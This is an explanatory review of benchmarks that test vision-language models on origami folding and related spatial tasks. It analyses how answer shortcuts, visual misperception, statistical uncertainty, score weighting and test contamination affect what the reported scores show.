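In the first experiment in *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?*, the AI model is given the front and back of one stage of an origami design and must pick the stage exactly one fold later. The wrong options come either from unrelated designs or from other stages of the same design. All 366 designs in Flat-Folder's collection could be used for questions with unrelated wrong options, and 255 had enough stages for questions with wrong options from the same design. The researchers then repeated the test with eight options instead of four.

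| Model (% correct) | Unrelated, 4 options | Same design, 4 options | Unrelated, 8 options | Same design, 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 96.2 | 43.4 | 93.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 95.7 | about 38 | 91.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 94.2 | 30.1 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 92.1 | about 38 | 89.1 | 22.6 |
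| GPT-5.4-Mini (2026) | 84.0 | below 32 | 77.9 | 25.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 (2024) | 30.0 | below 32 | 16.3 | 15.2 |

On an adjusted scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 95 with four unrelated options and 25 with four from the same design. With eight options, it scores 93 and 23. Taking the options from the same design therefore lowers its score by 70 points, while doubling their number lowers it by only 2. The largest Qwen3-VL model did worse than the two smaller ones on the harder version.

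A solver can still use a shortcut when all the options show the same design. A stage one fold away will usually look more like the starting picture than a stage six folds away, so picking the closest match should often give the right answer. The prompt includes instructions not to choose purely by similarity and to reject any option that undoes a fold or skips ahead. Even with these instructions, no model reached 50%.

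The prompt also forbids models from writing out their reasoning before they answer. The scores therefore measure how well the models did when they had to reply with a single letter, and some might have done better if they could have written out their reasoning first.

### Small edits to the fold instruction

In a second experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3-VL models the starting stage, some worked examples and the true instruction for the fold, written in OrigamiBench's folding language. They again varied the source of the wrong options. In the hardest version, the wrong options came from edits to that instruction.

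The wrong options in the main test change the fold's line, direction or layers, and a single option can combine several of these changes. Separate tests use one kind of change at a time.

| Source of wrong options | Questions | Guessing (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated designs | 173 | 25 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 61.0 |
| Same design | 173 | 25 | 40.3 | 56.9 | 69.2 |
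| Mixed edits | 172 | 25 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 34.1 |
| Line only | 172 | 25 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Direction only | 165 | 50 | 49.6 | 56.6 | 49.3 |
| Layers only | 9 | 50 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

With mixed edits, the two larger models did somewhat better than guessing. The smallest model scored 29.4% on 172 questions, which could be due to luck.

The first two rows are surprising because the two larger models did better when the wrong options came from the same design as the right answer. The paper credits the instruction, but the models had it in both versions. The choice of questions is a simpler explanation. The researchers used only the fourth and later folds of each sequence, so most other stages of the same design have fewer folds than the right answer. A solver could do well by picking the option that looks most folded. That wouldn't work with the unrelated options, which the researchers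 took from late stages of other sequences.

Line edits were, if anything, easier for the models to notice than direction edits. On the adjusted scale, the three models score 25, 13 and 14 on line edits, and −1, 13 and −1 on direction edits. The paper concludes instead that models notice a change of direction or layers more easily than a change to the line, but the raw percentages give that impression only because the direction and layer questions have two options instead of four.

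Qwen3-VL-32B's 56.6% on direction edits is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing would score that high about one time in 20, and always choosing the valley fold would score 56.4%, because 93 of the 165 correct folds are valleys. The layer results come from nine questions, too few to support any conclusion.

The direction scores deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Reversing a fold leaves the outline unchanged, so the right and wrong pictures should differ only in whether the moving part ends up in front or behind. The direction questions therefore test layer order, and two of the three models did no better than chance on them.

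### From lower scores to a lack of understanding

The argument that such drops show a lack of spatial understanding has four steps.

1. A solver who works out the fold knows what the result should look like, so similar wrong options should do little harm.
2. The models' scores fell sharply when the wrong options became similar.
3. The models therefore weren't working out the fold in most of these questions, and many of their right answers on the easy version came from matching.
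4. Models that don't work out the fold here lack spatial understanding.

The next-stage questions firmly support the second step. The drop is more than 50 points for each of the four strongest models, far more than chance could explain. The instruction questions support it more weakly, since two of the three models scored higher with same-design options than with unrelated ones.

The fourth step goes too far, because a model may be able to work out a fold and still not do so, particularly when it has to answer with one letter. The conclusion also covers only the models in the experiment, the newest of which were GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. GPT-6 Astra's strong result on *MindTopo*'s point-matching questions suggests that a later model might do much better.

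The first step assumes that the solver can tell the options apart. A model could work out the right fold and still fail to find it among the options. More than 40% of the designs in Flat-Folder's collection are in OrigamiBench's hard category, and one fold in such a design may change only a small part of the picture. For layer edits, the researchers required a change in just over 0.5% of the pixels in one of the two views, which in a 500 by 500 pixel picture is a square patch about 35 pixels wide.

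Poor visual perception is a less convincing explanation for the direction questions, where a whole flap is in front in one picture and behind in the other. Showing models the same pairs of pictures and asking only where they differ would settle the question, but the experiments don't include this check.

The first step also assumes that each question has one right answer. In the next-stage questions the fold is hidden, so the solver has to decide what counts as a single fold. If one option shows a bird with one wing folded down and another shows it with both folded down, either could count as the next step. The answer key follows the sequence Creasy produced. Human scores would show how often this matters, but the paper doesn't report any.

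Supplying the instruction removes that ambiguity, but the model then has to infer the grammar of the folding language from examples, because the prompt doesn't explain it. The coordinates also refer to the original flat sheet, while the pictures may be shifted or resized. A model that misplaces the fold line will choose the wrong picture even if it folds correctly along that line. The paper interprets the results as a sign that the models connect language and vision poorly, which is a different failing from not understanding folds.

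Together, the objections weaken the claim that these models can't reason about folding, but they do much less to show that the high scores reflect such reasoning. Concerns about fine detail and ambiguity don't make Qwen3-VL-32B's 96.2% with unrelated options evidence of folding, because the model could have earned most of that score by picking the picture that belonged to the same design.

### How people solve folding questions

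People also take shortcuts on paper-folding tests. Suppose someone folds a sheet once down the middle and punches a hole through both layers. A test-taker can cross out every option that has no hole where the punch went in, then every option whose holes aren't mirrored across the crease. If one option is left, they have the answer without imagining the paper opening.

*Knowing when to fold 'em* (2019) examined four possible strategies for the Paper Folding Test, whose instructions encourage people to unfold the paper in their minds. Most participants kept to a single strategy, and simple rules of thumb were more common than mental unfolding. The study recommends redesigning the test to also measure which strategy people use.

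Earlier research had found more switching between strategies. Kyllonen (1981), in *Models of Strategy and Strategy-Shifting in Spatial Visualization Performance*, timed 30 male students as they took in a problem, built up the result and compared it with an answer. Different mathematical models fitted different students, which suggests that they solved the same problems in different ways. In some of the best-fitting models, students often changed strategy as the problems changed. In a chapter of *Aptitude, Learning, and Instruction* (Snow, Federico and Montague, 1981), Snow adds that people can often solve spatial problems by logical analysis instead of imagery, and that changing strategy during a test may strongly affect the final score.

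One common approach, which psychologists call constructive matching, is to work out the answer and then look for it among the options. Another, response elimination, is to reject the options one by one. In *Matrix Completion Strategies Across Development*, Niebaum and Munakata describe constructive matching as more demanding on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Their research is on puzzles in which people complete a grid of shapes, but keeping track of a partly folded sheet places a similar demand on working memory.

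People can also pass these tests by elimination, so a right answer is weak evidence of mental folding in either a person or a model. For people, though, psychologists have other evidence, such as response times. *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks* (1990) uses response times to estimate who is rotating an object mentally and who is applying a non-spatial rule.

Human shortcuts also differ in how much geometry they use. The rule that holes must mirror each other across a crease is true of folding, and it still works when the wrong options are similar to the right one. The rule that every fold doubles the holes is only partly right. Preferring the most familiar outline uses no geometry. In OrigamiBench, whatever method the models used stopped working when the options became similar, which counts against them.

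Better-designed wrong options can help identify how a test-taker reached an answer. The *Mental Folding Test for Children (MFTC)*, for ages four to seven, uses the same kinds of wrong option in every question. If a child keeps choosing the same kind, the tester can work out the child's strategy and tell poor mental folding from guessing. OrigamiBench's single-edit questions come close to this design, but the paper reports only how often models were right, not which wrong line they chose most often.

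### Right choices with faulty explanations

Another way to check how a model reached a right answer is to ask it for the reason. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,000 questions about computer-generated rooms. Each question shows four views of a room, one of them after a single change, such as moving or rotating a piece of furniture. The model has to pick that view and explain what in it contradicts the others.

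In one example, a basketball appears in views B and D but not in A or C. View C is consistent with B and D because the ball's location is outside the picture. View A shows that location without a ball, so A is the odd one out. A solver who notices only that the ball is missing can't decide between A and C.

People chose the right view 83.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro. Cao and colleagues then checked whether each correct choice came with accurate and sufficient visual evidence. Ten copies of Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations, and human reviewers made the final decisions.

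| Change to the room | Astra Pro, right view (%) | Astra Pro, right view and valid evidence (%) | People, right view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1 | 85.1 | 97.0 |
| Object replaced or altered | 83.2 | 78.2 | 97.0 |
| Room mirrored | 64.4 | 56.4 | 95.0 |
| Object removed | 61.4 | 57.4 | 98.0 |
| Object moved | 27.2 | 20.4 | 71.6 |
| Object rotated | 7.2 | 5.2 | 76.0 |
| All questions | 39.7 | 34.9 | 83.3 |

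Across six models from 2026, 404 of 1,368 correct choices (29.5%) lacked valid support. The share was 12% for Astra Pro and 37% for the other five combined. Gemini 3.5 Flash would rank first on rotated objects by correct choices alone, with 33 out of 346, but it gave valid evidence for just four of them.

The grades apply to the evidence a model wrote down, which may not match the process that produced its choice. A model could find the right view for a good reason and describe that reason badly, or choose by luck and write a convincing explanation. A faulty explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model guessed, and the 29.5% is a rough guide to how many right answers lack a sound basis.

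This benchmark addresses appearance-based shortcuts more directly than OrigamiBench does. Cao and colleagues had 17 vision encoders pick the view that looked least like the other three. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so picking the most different-looking view doesn't reliably identify the odd one. A similar test of OrigamiBench's unrelated options would show how much of the 96.2% simple image comparison could reach.

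A pilot study on 100 questions also addresses the objection that the models may fail because they cannot see the changes. When the researchers replaced a misleading view with a clear frontal one and kept the same changed object, Astra Pro's score reached 100% for removed and swapped objects. Four of the other five models scored at least 80% on removed, swapped and altered objects. These models could evidently see such changes, so much of their difficulty lay in relating one viewpoint to another. Moved objects remained harder. Astra Pro's score on them rose from below 30% to just above 60%.

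Training can raise scores without making the answers dependable. After Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) on 700 of the questions, with explanations, its accuracy in unfamiliar rooms rose from 21.9% to 41.8%. But when they showed it each test question four times, with the views in a different order each time, it picked the right view all four times for only 11.9% of the questions. A solver that had found the contradiction would have no reason to pick a different view when the order changed.

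### Answers worked out with coordinates or code

A model might also avoid mental imagery. It could write down the coordinates of every corner, reflect them across each crease and compare the result with the options, or write a program to do so. Researchers have reasons for and against counting this as spatial understanding.

The argument for the method is that it passes the tests set out above. With coordinates, a model can distinguish options that differ by one fold, work out the view from any side, handle new shapes and detect impossible patterns. People use analysis as well as imagery, and their answers are not marked wrong for it. Cao and colleagues accept matching and three-dimensional reconstruction as legitimate strategies if visible evidence supports the answer.

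One argument against counting such answers as spatial reasoning is that if a test is meant to measure visualization, a score that comes from applying a rule measures something else. *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks* treats whether people visualize or use rules as a basic difference between them. Visualization and analysis may not be interchangeable even for the same person. In *Picture This or Analyze That*, Jaeger, Scarboro and Heydari (2022) told people to solve paper-folding problems by one method or the other. People with high spatial skill did worse when told to analyse, while the instruction made no difference to the others. Few people would say that the program Flat-Folder understands paper, although it solves folding problems far beyond any person's reach.

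Flat-Folder, however, starts from coordinates that somebody else has supplied. Another experiment with Astra Pro suggests that getting from a picture to coordinates is a large part of the problem. On 100 selected questions about rooms, it chose the right view 40% of the time when given advice on how to compare the views, and 61% when also given each camera's position, direction and lens settings. For moved objects, its score rose from 20% to 70%, and it gave valid evidence for every one of those correct choices.

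When GPT-6 Astra had to build its own 3D reconstruction without the camera data, it scored 47% overall and answered only three of the 20 questions about moved objects correctly. It could use the geometry when it was given the cameras' positions, but it was poor at recovering it from the pictures.

If spatial understanding means being able to work out the result when conditions change, a model that reads the coordinates from the drawing and calculates correctly has shown it. A model that receives the coordinates in the prompt has shown only that it can calculate the result from them. When a model uses software tools, its score is likewise much easier to interpret if researchers state whether the model itself wrote the code, chose the coordinates and read them from the image. Whether the model forms anything like a mental image is a separate question that answers alone can't settle.

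## Wrong answers and what they say about seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer can have several causes too. If a model answers white in the opening example, it may have misread the colour of a line. It may instead have read every line correctly but folded incorrectly, or worked out green but given the wrong letter. Researchers try to separate these causes by removing one part of the task at a time and checking whether the score rises.

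| Stage | Possible mistake with the coloured square | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the drawing | Taking a blue line for the red one | Replace the drawing with exact text that lists every line and fold direction |
| Understanding the task | Naming the colour on the table instead of the one on top | Show the finished result and ask the same question |
| Applying a fold | Moving the left half across but leaving it face up | Describe the sheet exactly and ask for the result of one fold |
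| Remembering earlier folds | Forgetting that the left half is already face down | Supply the state of the sheet after every fold |
| Reporting the answer | Working out green but choosing the letter for white | State the result in words and ask for the matching letter |

These experiments rarely isolate one stage perfectly. A model given exact text doesn't have to read a drawing, but it still has to make sense of a list of coordinates. With pictures of the intermediate states, it has less to remember but more drawings to read. The results are therefore easier to interpret when researchers try several changes on the same task.

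### Cube nets with part of the work removed

*Unfolding Spatial Cognition* (Li, Bigverdi and colleagues, 2025) presents STARE, a benchmark with about 320 cube-net questions. In each, the model must decide whether a flat pattern of labelled squares folds into a closed cube. Half of the patterns do. In the others, some faces overlap or separate.

| What GPT-4o (2024) received | What it no longer had to do | Score (%) |
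|---|---|---|
| A picture of the net | Nothing removed | 50.2 |
| The picture and the folding steps in words | Choose the order of the folds | 50.4 |
| The picture, the steps and pictures of the partly folded net | Remember earlier folds | 52.2 |
| The net as a grid of numbers in text | Read a drawing | 57.0 |
| The finished shape | Fold the net | 100.0 |

Guessing would score about 50%. The first three scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms in one number, so small differences between rows mean little.

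GPT-4o was always right when it saw the finished shape, so it understood the question and could report an answer. It could also read most of the flat drawing. In separate questions, it named every colour correctly and was right 94.1% of the time about which squares were connected. In a direct comparison, replacing the picture with text raised its score only from 56.0% to 57.0%. These results suggest that its main difficulty was the folding.

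The text version still requires some visual work. It shows six squares in a row as "123456", but most nets have several rows, so the model must line up the characters across rows to work out which squares touch. A list of the shared edges would be a cleaner test.

GPT-4o's score of 52.2% with intermediate pictures is poor evidence about whether it forgets earlier folds. The pictures should have made remembering those folds unnecessary, but GPT-4o could barely read them. When Li and colleagues asked whether a particular face was already folded, it answered correctly only 57.4% of the time.

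The two undergraduates who took the test scored 99.0% with or without these pictures, but the pictures cut their average time from 15.4 to 6.0 seconds. Among the models, o1 (2024) gained about two points with the pictures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) lost less than one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) rose from 35.2% to 53.4%, but it may only have stopped giving the same answer to most questions. Always answering "yes" would score about 33%, close to the model's score without the pictures, if the F1 score is an average over both answers.

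Cai and colleagues (2025) later gave the STARE questions to GPT-5. With their own standard prompt, intermediate pictures helped on all four tasks that had them. With STARE's official prompt, the pictures helped on cube nets and tangrams (puzzles about fitting flat pieces together) but lowered scores on tasks that involved moving, turning or resizing shapes. How well a model uses such pictures can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt.

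Reading the picture mattered more in STARE's easier tasks. For changes to flat shapes, exact text raised GPT-4o's score from 75.1% to 87.5%, which halved its errors. It also raised the tangram score from 62.5% to 72.6%, but that gain may not come from fitting the pieces together. Li and colleagues found a solver could get about 75% of the basic tangram questions right by only comparing the total area of the pieces with the area to fill.

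*FlowBench* (2026) also isolates the step in which a solver updates a scene, by comparing questions whose answer changes after a motion with questions whose answer stays the same. People were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same and 68.5% of those whose answer changed. When the changed answer was about depth order, they scored 54%, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the motion.

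GPT-6 Astra (2026) scored 94.2% on *FlowBench* questions about relations such as which object is closer, while people scored 87.2%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. It still suggests that people often fail to update a scene too, and that the newest models can handle some updates. A folding sequence is harder because an error in one update carries over into the next.

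### Sorting wrong answers by cause

Researchers can also read a model's wrong answers and label the first thing that went wrong in each. Ge and colleagues did this for MindTopo, which tests topological relations, the ones that survive bending and stretching. Bending a string of beads changes the distances between them but not their order, and pulling on a knotted closed loop cannot turn it into a plain ring. Folding preserves some of these relations, since neighbouring points on the paper stay connected.

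MindTopo has eight kinds of question about such relations and five planning puzzles, in which the model makes a series of moves. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on the questions and 49.8% on the puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from 2026, came second with 24.3% and 19.8%.

Ge and colleagues labelled 910 failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and InternVL3.5-241B (2025), and found mistakes at every stage. In one puzzle, any tile could swap places with the empty square, but both models often played it as an ordinary sliding puzzle, in which only tiles next to the empty square can move. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 67.1% of the failures on that puzzle.

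Other failures came from how models delivered their answers. In 46.4% of the questions InternVL failed, it didn't follow the instructions for answering, mostly because its response was cut off before it reached an answer. Counting these as errors is fair if the test measures whether a model gives a usable answer, but they aren't evidence that the model misunderstood the shape.

Across all MindTopo question types, misreading the picture was the most common cause of failure, at 47.5%. Errors in predicting how a scene changes caused only 11.4% of failures, or 64. About 55 of those 64 came from the point-matching questions about folded paper, where they made up 78.6% of failures, so the overall pattern doesn't hold for that task.

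The labelling method makes this result more convincing. Each failure got one label, for its earliest cause, so if a model misread the picture and then also folded it wrongly, the failure counted as misreading. Folding errors still dominated the paper-folding task. However, both models scored close to chance on it, so some of their answers may have been guesses with no clear cause.

The folding questions use sequences of 10 pictures at the easy level and 14 at the hard level. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% on the shorter sequences and 55.3% on the longer ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 18.7% to 0.7%. These drops are consistent with models forgetting where points are as a sequence goes on, but the longer sequences may also contain harder folds. Asking about the same point after each picture would show where a model loses track of it.

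### How much poor eyesight explains

The strongest support for blaming wrong answers on poor visual perception comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs without steam or naming the colours of letters in a sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

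Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped questions into sets of four similar versions and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. When Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a model has misread a crease, more reasoning about the wrong pattern is unlikely to help.

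The 73% figure applies only to this benchmark, which isn't a folding test. About 58% of its questions include a picture, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes of failure after reading one failed response for each question and model. A second AI model's labels gave 72%, but people only spot-checked the labels.

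The share of errors blamed on perception depends on where researchers draw the line between seeing and reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* counts following a path through a picture as perception, although this takes several steps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has a separate category for inferring what the picture doesn't show directly. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to such inferences and 5% to abstract reasoning. Working out the hidden layers of a folded sheet could fall into any of the three categories.

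Basic perception was still unreliable in 2026. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), 61.8% of the counting questions and 24.6% of the contour-recognition questions were answered incorrectly by all eight models in the initial comparison, in each of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra was added after these results and ranked first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 abilities.

When a model describes a picture wrongly, the part that processes images may still have worked correctly. In one experiment, researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B (2026) two opposite views of each of a set of objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, and asked it to count the blocks of each colour. It got every count right for only 3.0% of the objects. When the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, it got every count right in 52.4% of cases. Treating gold and yellow as the same colour raised the score for tiles to 89.8%, but the score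 for solid objects to only 6.0%.

The researchers then trained a small program to read the counts from the image data as it enters the language model. The program recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects. The language model therefore received most of the information but failed to use it. Training only the language model on 800 examples raised its score to 68.6%. Sharper pictures or a better vision encoder would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

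Misreading the image therefore only partly explains low folding scores. It explains many errors when the transformation is simple, as with STARE's flat shapes. But exact text descriptions barely helped GPT-4o with cube nets, and o3 (2025) solved only about a quarter of MentalBlackboard's hole-punching problems when they were presented as text. So these models also had serious trouble applying the folds.

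Newer models may have a different mix of seeing and reasoning errors. GPT-6 Astra's result on MindTopo's folding questions suggests that it is much better at following folds than earlier models, so misread drawings could account for a larger share of its remaining errors. Giving it each crease pattern both as a picture and as a list of coordinates would test this.

### Drawing as an aid to reasoning

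People often sketch a problem they can't picture, and some AI models can now generate images while they reason. Ge and colleagues tested whether drawing helps models solve problems. They let models call an image generator, GPT-Image-2, up to ten times per problem to draw what would happen next. Each score below comes from 105 problems.

| Task (% solved) | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with drawings | InternVL3.5-241B alone | InternVL3.5-241B with drawings |
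|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about knots and linked loops | 25.7 | 60.0 | 42.9 | 56.2 |
| Questions about sheep inside fences | 19.0 | 57.1 | 17.1 | 30.5 |
| Finding connections in a maze | 15.2 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Moving rope ends until no ropes cross | 23.8 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Drawings helped a lot with knots and fences but not with mazes, and both models did worse at untangling ropes. The test didn't include folding, so the gains on knots are weak evidence that drawings would help with paper folding.

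Generated pictures can also break the rules of the problem. Ge and colleagues checked 1,890 videos that six video generators made of three of the planning puzzles. On one puzzle, the best generator reached a solved position in 35.2% of its videos, but none of the 1,890 videos followed the rules from start to finish. Such videos would be especially hard to use for folding, because a flap that changed length or passed through another layer would make every later picture misleading.

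*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) applies the idea to problems closer to those in folding and rotation tests. Its seven tasks include working out how a folded sheet looks when opened and picturing a solid structure from another side. The paper presents them as tasks that people solve using visual experience, such as familiarity with symmetry, which makes them well suited to testing whether generated images help.

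For rotation, the clearest gain so far comes from software that transforms the original image exactly, as in o3's letter-rotation test. FoldingAgent's origami simulator provides equally exact pictures of folded paper. With either tool, the model still has to choose each turn or fold and interpret the resulting image, but it doesn't have to draw the image itself.

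## Whether the scores are sound and comparable across models

A gap between two scores can come from a difference between the models, luck, the scoring formula or the way the researchers ran the test. On the 350 naming questions in *ORIGAMISPACE*, GPT-4o (2024) scored 42.71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 42.68%. The difference is about a tenth of one question, so the two models are tied.

### How much luck goes into a score

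*ORIGAMISPACE* gives these scores as 42.71 ± 0.66 and 42.68 ± 0.14. The plus-or-minus figures come from three runs on the same questions, so they describe how much a model's answers vary from run to run. They don't show how much its score would change with a different set of crease patterns, which is usually a much larger source of error. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is

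√(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 42.7% on 350 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice as large, so each model's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Running the same questions again doesn't reduce this margin. Adding new questions does, but halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The two models stay level even on all 1,500 multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4o averages 47.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.6%.

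Some of the plus-or-minus figures are also too small to be right. VideoLLaMA3-7B's score for locating points is 29.06 ± 0.02, but one answer out of 300 is worth 0.33 points. If one answer had changed in one run, the spread would be at least four times the published figure. Three runs of 300 questions also can't average 29.06%, since 261 correct answers out of 900 give 29.00% and 262 give 29.11%. The researchers may have left out some replies, such as ones a program couldn't read.

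The standard error formula is accurate only if the questions are independent, and often they are not. In *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?*, the 173 questions with a fold instruction come from only 68 folding sequences. A model that misreads one sheet may get several questions about it wrong. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.8 points if the questions are independent and 6.1 points if the model gets all the questions from each sequence right or all of them wrong. The true standard error is probably between the two.

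*GamiBench* has only 49 simple patterns and 137 complex ones, so a score of 50% has a 95% margin of about 14 points in the simple group and 8 in the complex one. GPT-4o's score drops by 22.5 points between the groups, but this could be luck. For one model chosen in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the table has 21 models, and the probability that at least one of them shows such a gap by chance is more than 10%. GPT-5's lead is much less likely to be luck. It chose the right picture for 116 of the 186 patterns, and the next best model did so for 84.

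Very short tests can distinguish only models that differ greatly in ability. *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, used the Revised Purdue Spatial Visualization Test, a standard 30-question rotation test for people. It lists earlier scores of 16.7% (five correct answers) for GPT-4, 23.3% (seven) for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 16.7% (five) for Llama 3.2. Each question has five options, so guessing would average six correct answers.

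A fairer way to compare two models is to count the questions that only one of them got right. Suppose there are 100 such questions out of 350. If the models were equally good, each should get about 50 of them right, and a 60 to 40 split is about the smallest that would rarely happen by chance. That split would put the leader 20 questions, or 5.7 percentage points, ahead. This method requires each model's result on every question, not just its total score.

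### How weighting changes a ranking

*GamiBench*'s overall score is the average of the simple and complex percentages. There are far fewer simple patterns, so each one counts 2.8 times as much as a complex one. The last column of the table gives every pattern equal weight.

| Model | Simple patterns right (of 49) | Complex patterns right (of 137) | Published average (%) | Every pattern counted once (%) |
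|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 33 | 83 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30 | 53 | 50.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 24 | 60 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) | 17 | 66 | 41.5 | 44.6 |

GPT-4o is 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the published average but one pattern behind it in the simple count. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rises from joint ninth to joint third.

Counting every pattern once is the more natural way to measure how often a model picks the right picture. Weighting the crease-count groups equally would make sense if they tested two different skills that a researcher cared about equally, but that is hard to argue here because the number of creases turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. With either method, the three models below GPT-5 are too close to rank.

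### Testing conditions

*Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* reports that Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) scored 96.2% in one experiment and 49.3% in another, although both used four-option questions with wrong options taken from unrelated designs. The second experiment used different origami, added a fold instruction and worked examples, and allowed brief written reasoning, which was not allowed in the first. A reader told only that both experiments were "next stage, unrelated options" could not explain the 47-point difference.

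In the same paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) scored a little over 50% with four unrelated options but 71.0% with eight. Extra wrong options should make a question harder, and the rise is far too large to be luck on 366 questions. Something else must have changed between the two runs, such as the choice of wrong pictures or how reliably the program could extract answers from the model's replies.

The order of the options can also affect scores. Several models in *GamiBench* tended to favour a particular letter, such as A, whatever the pictures showed. *GamiBench* assigned the right picture to a letter at random, so a model that always answered A on the 49 simple patterns could easily score anywhere from about 12% to 37% by chance. *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* avoids this in its next-stage questions by placing the right answer equally often at each letter. Repeating every question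 with the options in a different order would reveal models that choose by position.

Written reasoning can raise or lower a model's score. *LRR-Bench* (2025) tested models on spatial questions with and without it, and found that neither approach was consistently better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts only the scores with reasoning from Wang and colleagues' SpatialViz-Bench. This puts models such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct (2025) at a disadvantage, because they scored higher when they answered directly.

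Software tools can affect scores more than the choice of model. Moriya and colleagues gave three 2026 models the same five folding sequences and rated how closely the results matched the demonstrated folds, from 0 to 1. When the models wrote crease patterns directly, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.37, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.55. With the FoldingAgent system, they averaged 0.73, 0.75 and 0.79, respectively. Five sequences are too few to rank the models, but each model's average rose by at least 0.24 with the system, which is more than the 0.18 gap between the best and worst models without it.

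Model names are often too vague to show which model was tested. "GPT-5.6" could mean Sol, Terra or Luna, which scored 0.336, 0.308 and 0.226 on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. *GamiBench* lists this, along with its use of a single prompt, as a limit on reproducing its results.

The reliability of a human score depends on the number of people tested as well as the number of questions. On *ORIGAMISPACE*'s layering questions, GPT-4o matched the human average, but that average came from only five laypeople. If a sixth person had scored 80%, the average would have risen by about five points and GPT-4o would have looked clearly worse than people. The paper doesn't report how much the five people's scores varied. *GamiBench* and *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* have no human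 scores.

### Questions that models may have seen before

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The three main origami benchmarks all risk contamination because they use Flat-Folder's example files, which are public.

The files have names such as "065_komatsu_Dolphin", which identify the designer and subject of each crease pattern. A model that had trained on them could recognise the dolphin's pattern and choose the dolphin without working out any folds. Memory would help less with the next-stage questions, because the researchers computed and drew the intermediate stages themselves. It could lower scores on *GamiBench*'s impossible patterns, because a model that remembered the original butterfly might overlook the altered creases.

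The scores show little sign that models memorised the collection. The 21 models in *GamiBench* averaged below 40% on the valid patterns, and a model that had memorised them should have scored much higher. Models could still have done better on a few famous designs because they had seen them before. A researcher could check this by comparing scores on the public patterns with scores on new designs of similar complexity.

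Even if no model was trained on the collection, good scores on two of these benchmarks are weaker evidence than good scores on two benchmarks with separate designs.

Researchers usually guard against memorised answers by generating new questions. Ge and colleagues adapted Origami Simulator to place dots on a sheet of paper, then fold and turn it in front of a fixed camera. In their hard questions, the paper turns back and forth through a total of 288° to 419°, and up to eight of the lettered dots start on the underside, where they stay hidden until the paper turns over.

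Generated folds tend to be less like real origami. In *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?*, the folding programs that people copied from tutorials average 7.7 statements, while the random ones average 3.3. Long random sequences are more likely to contain an invalid fold, so most of the valid ones are short. They also seldom produce a recognisable object, which removes the naming shortcut but also part of what makes origami interesting as a test. If the generator is public, a company can train a model on thousands of similar questions, so the model may be practised at the format even though each question is new.

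Researchers can also keep a test private. The paper that used the Purdue rotation test does not include the 30 questions, partly so that researchers could use them with people later. This protects the answers but makes them harder for others to check.

### Whether one spatial score predicts another

If folding, rotation and layering draw on one underlying ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the others. Researchers measure this by correlating scores on two tasks across models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

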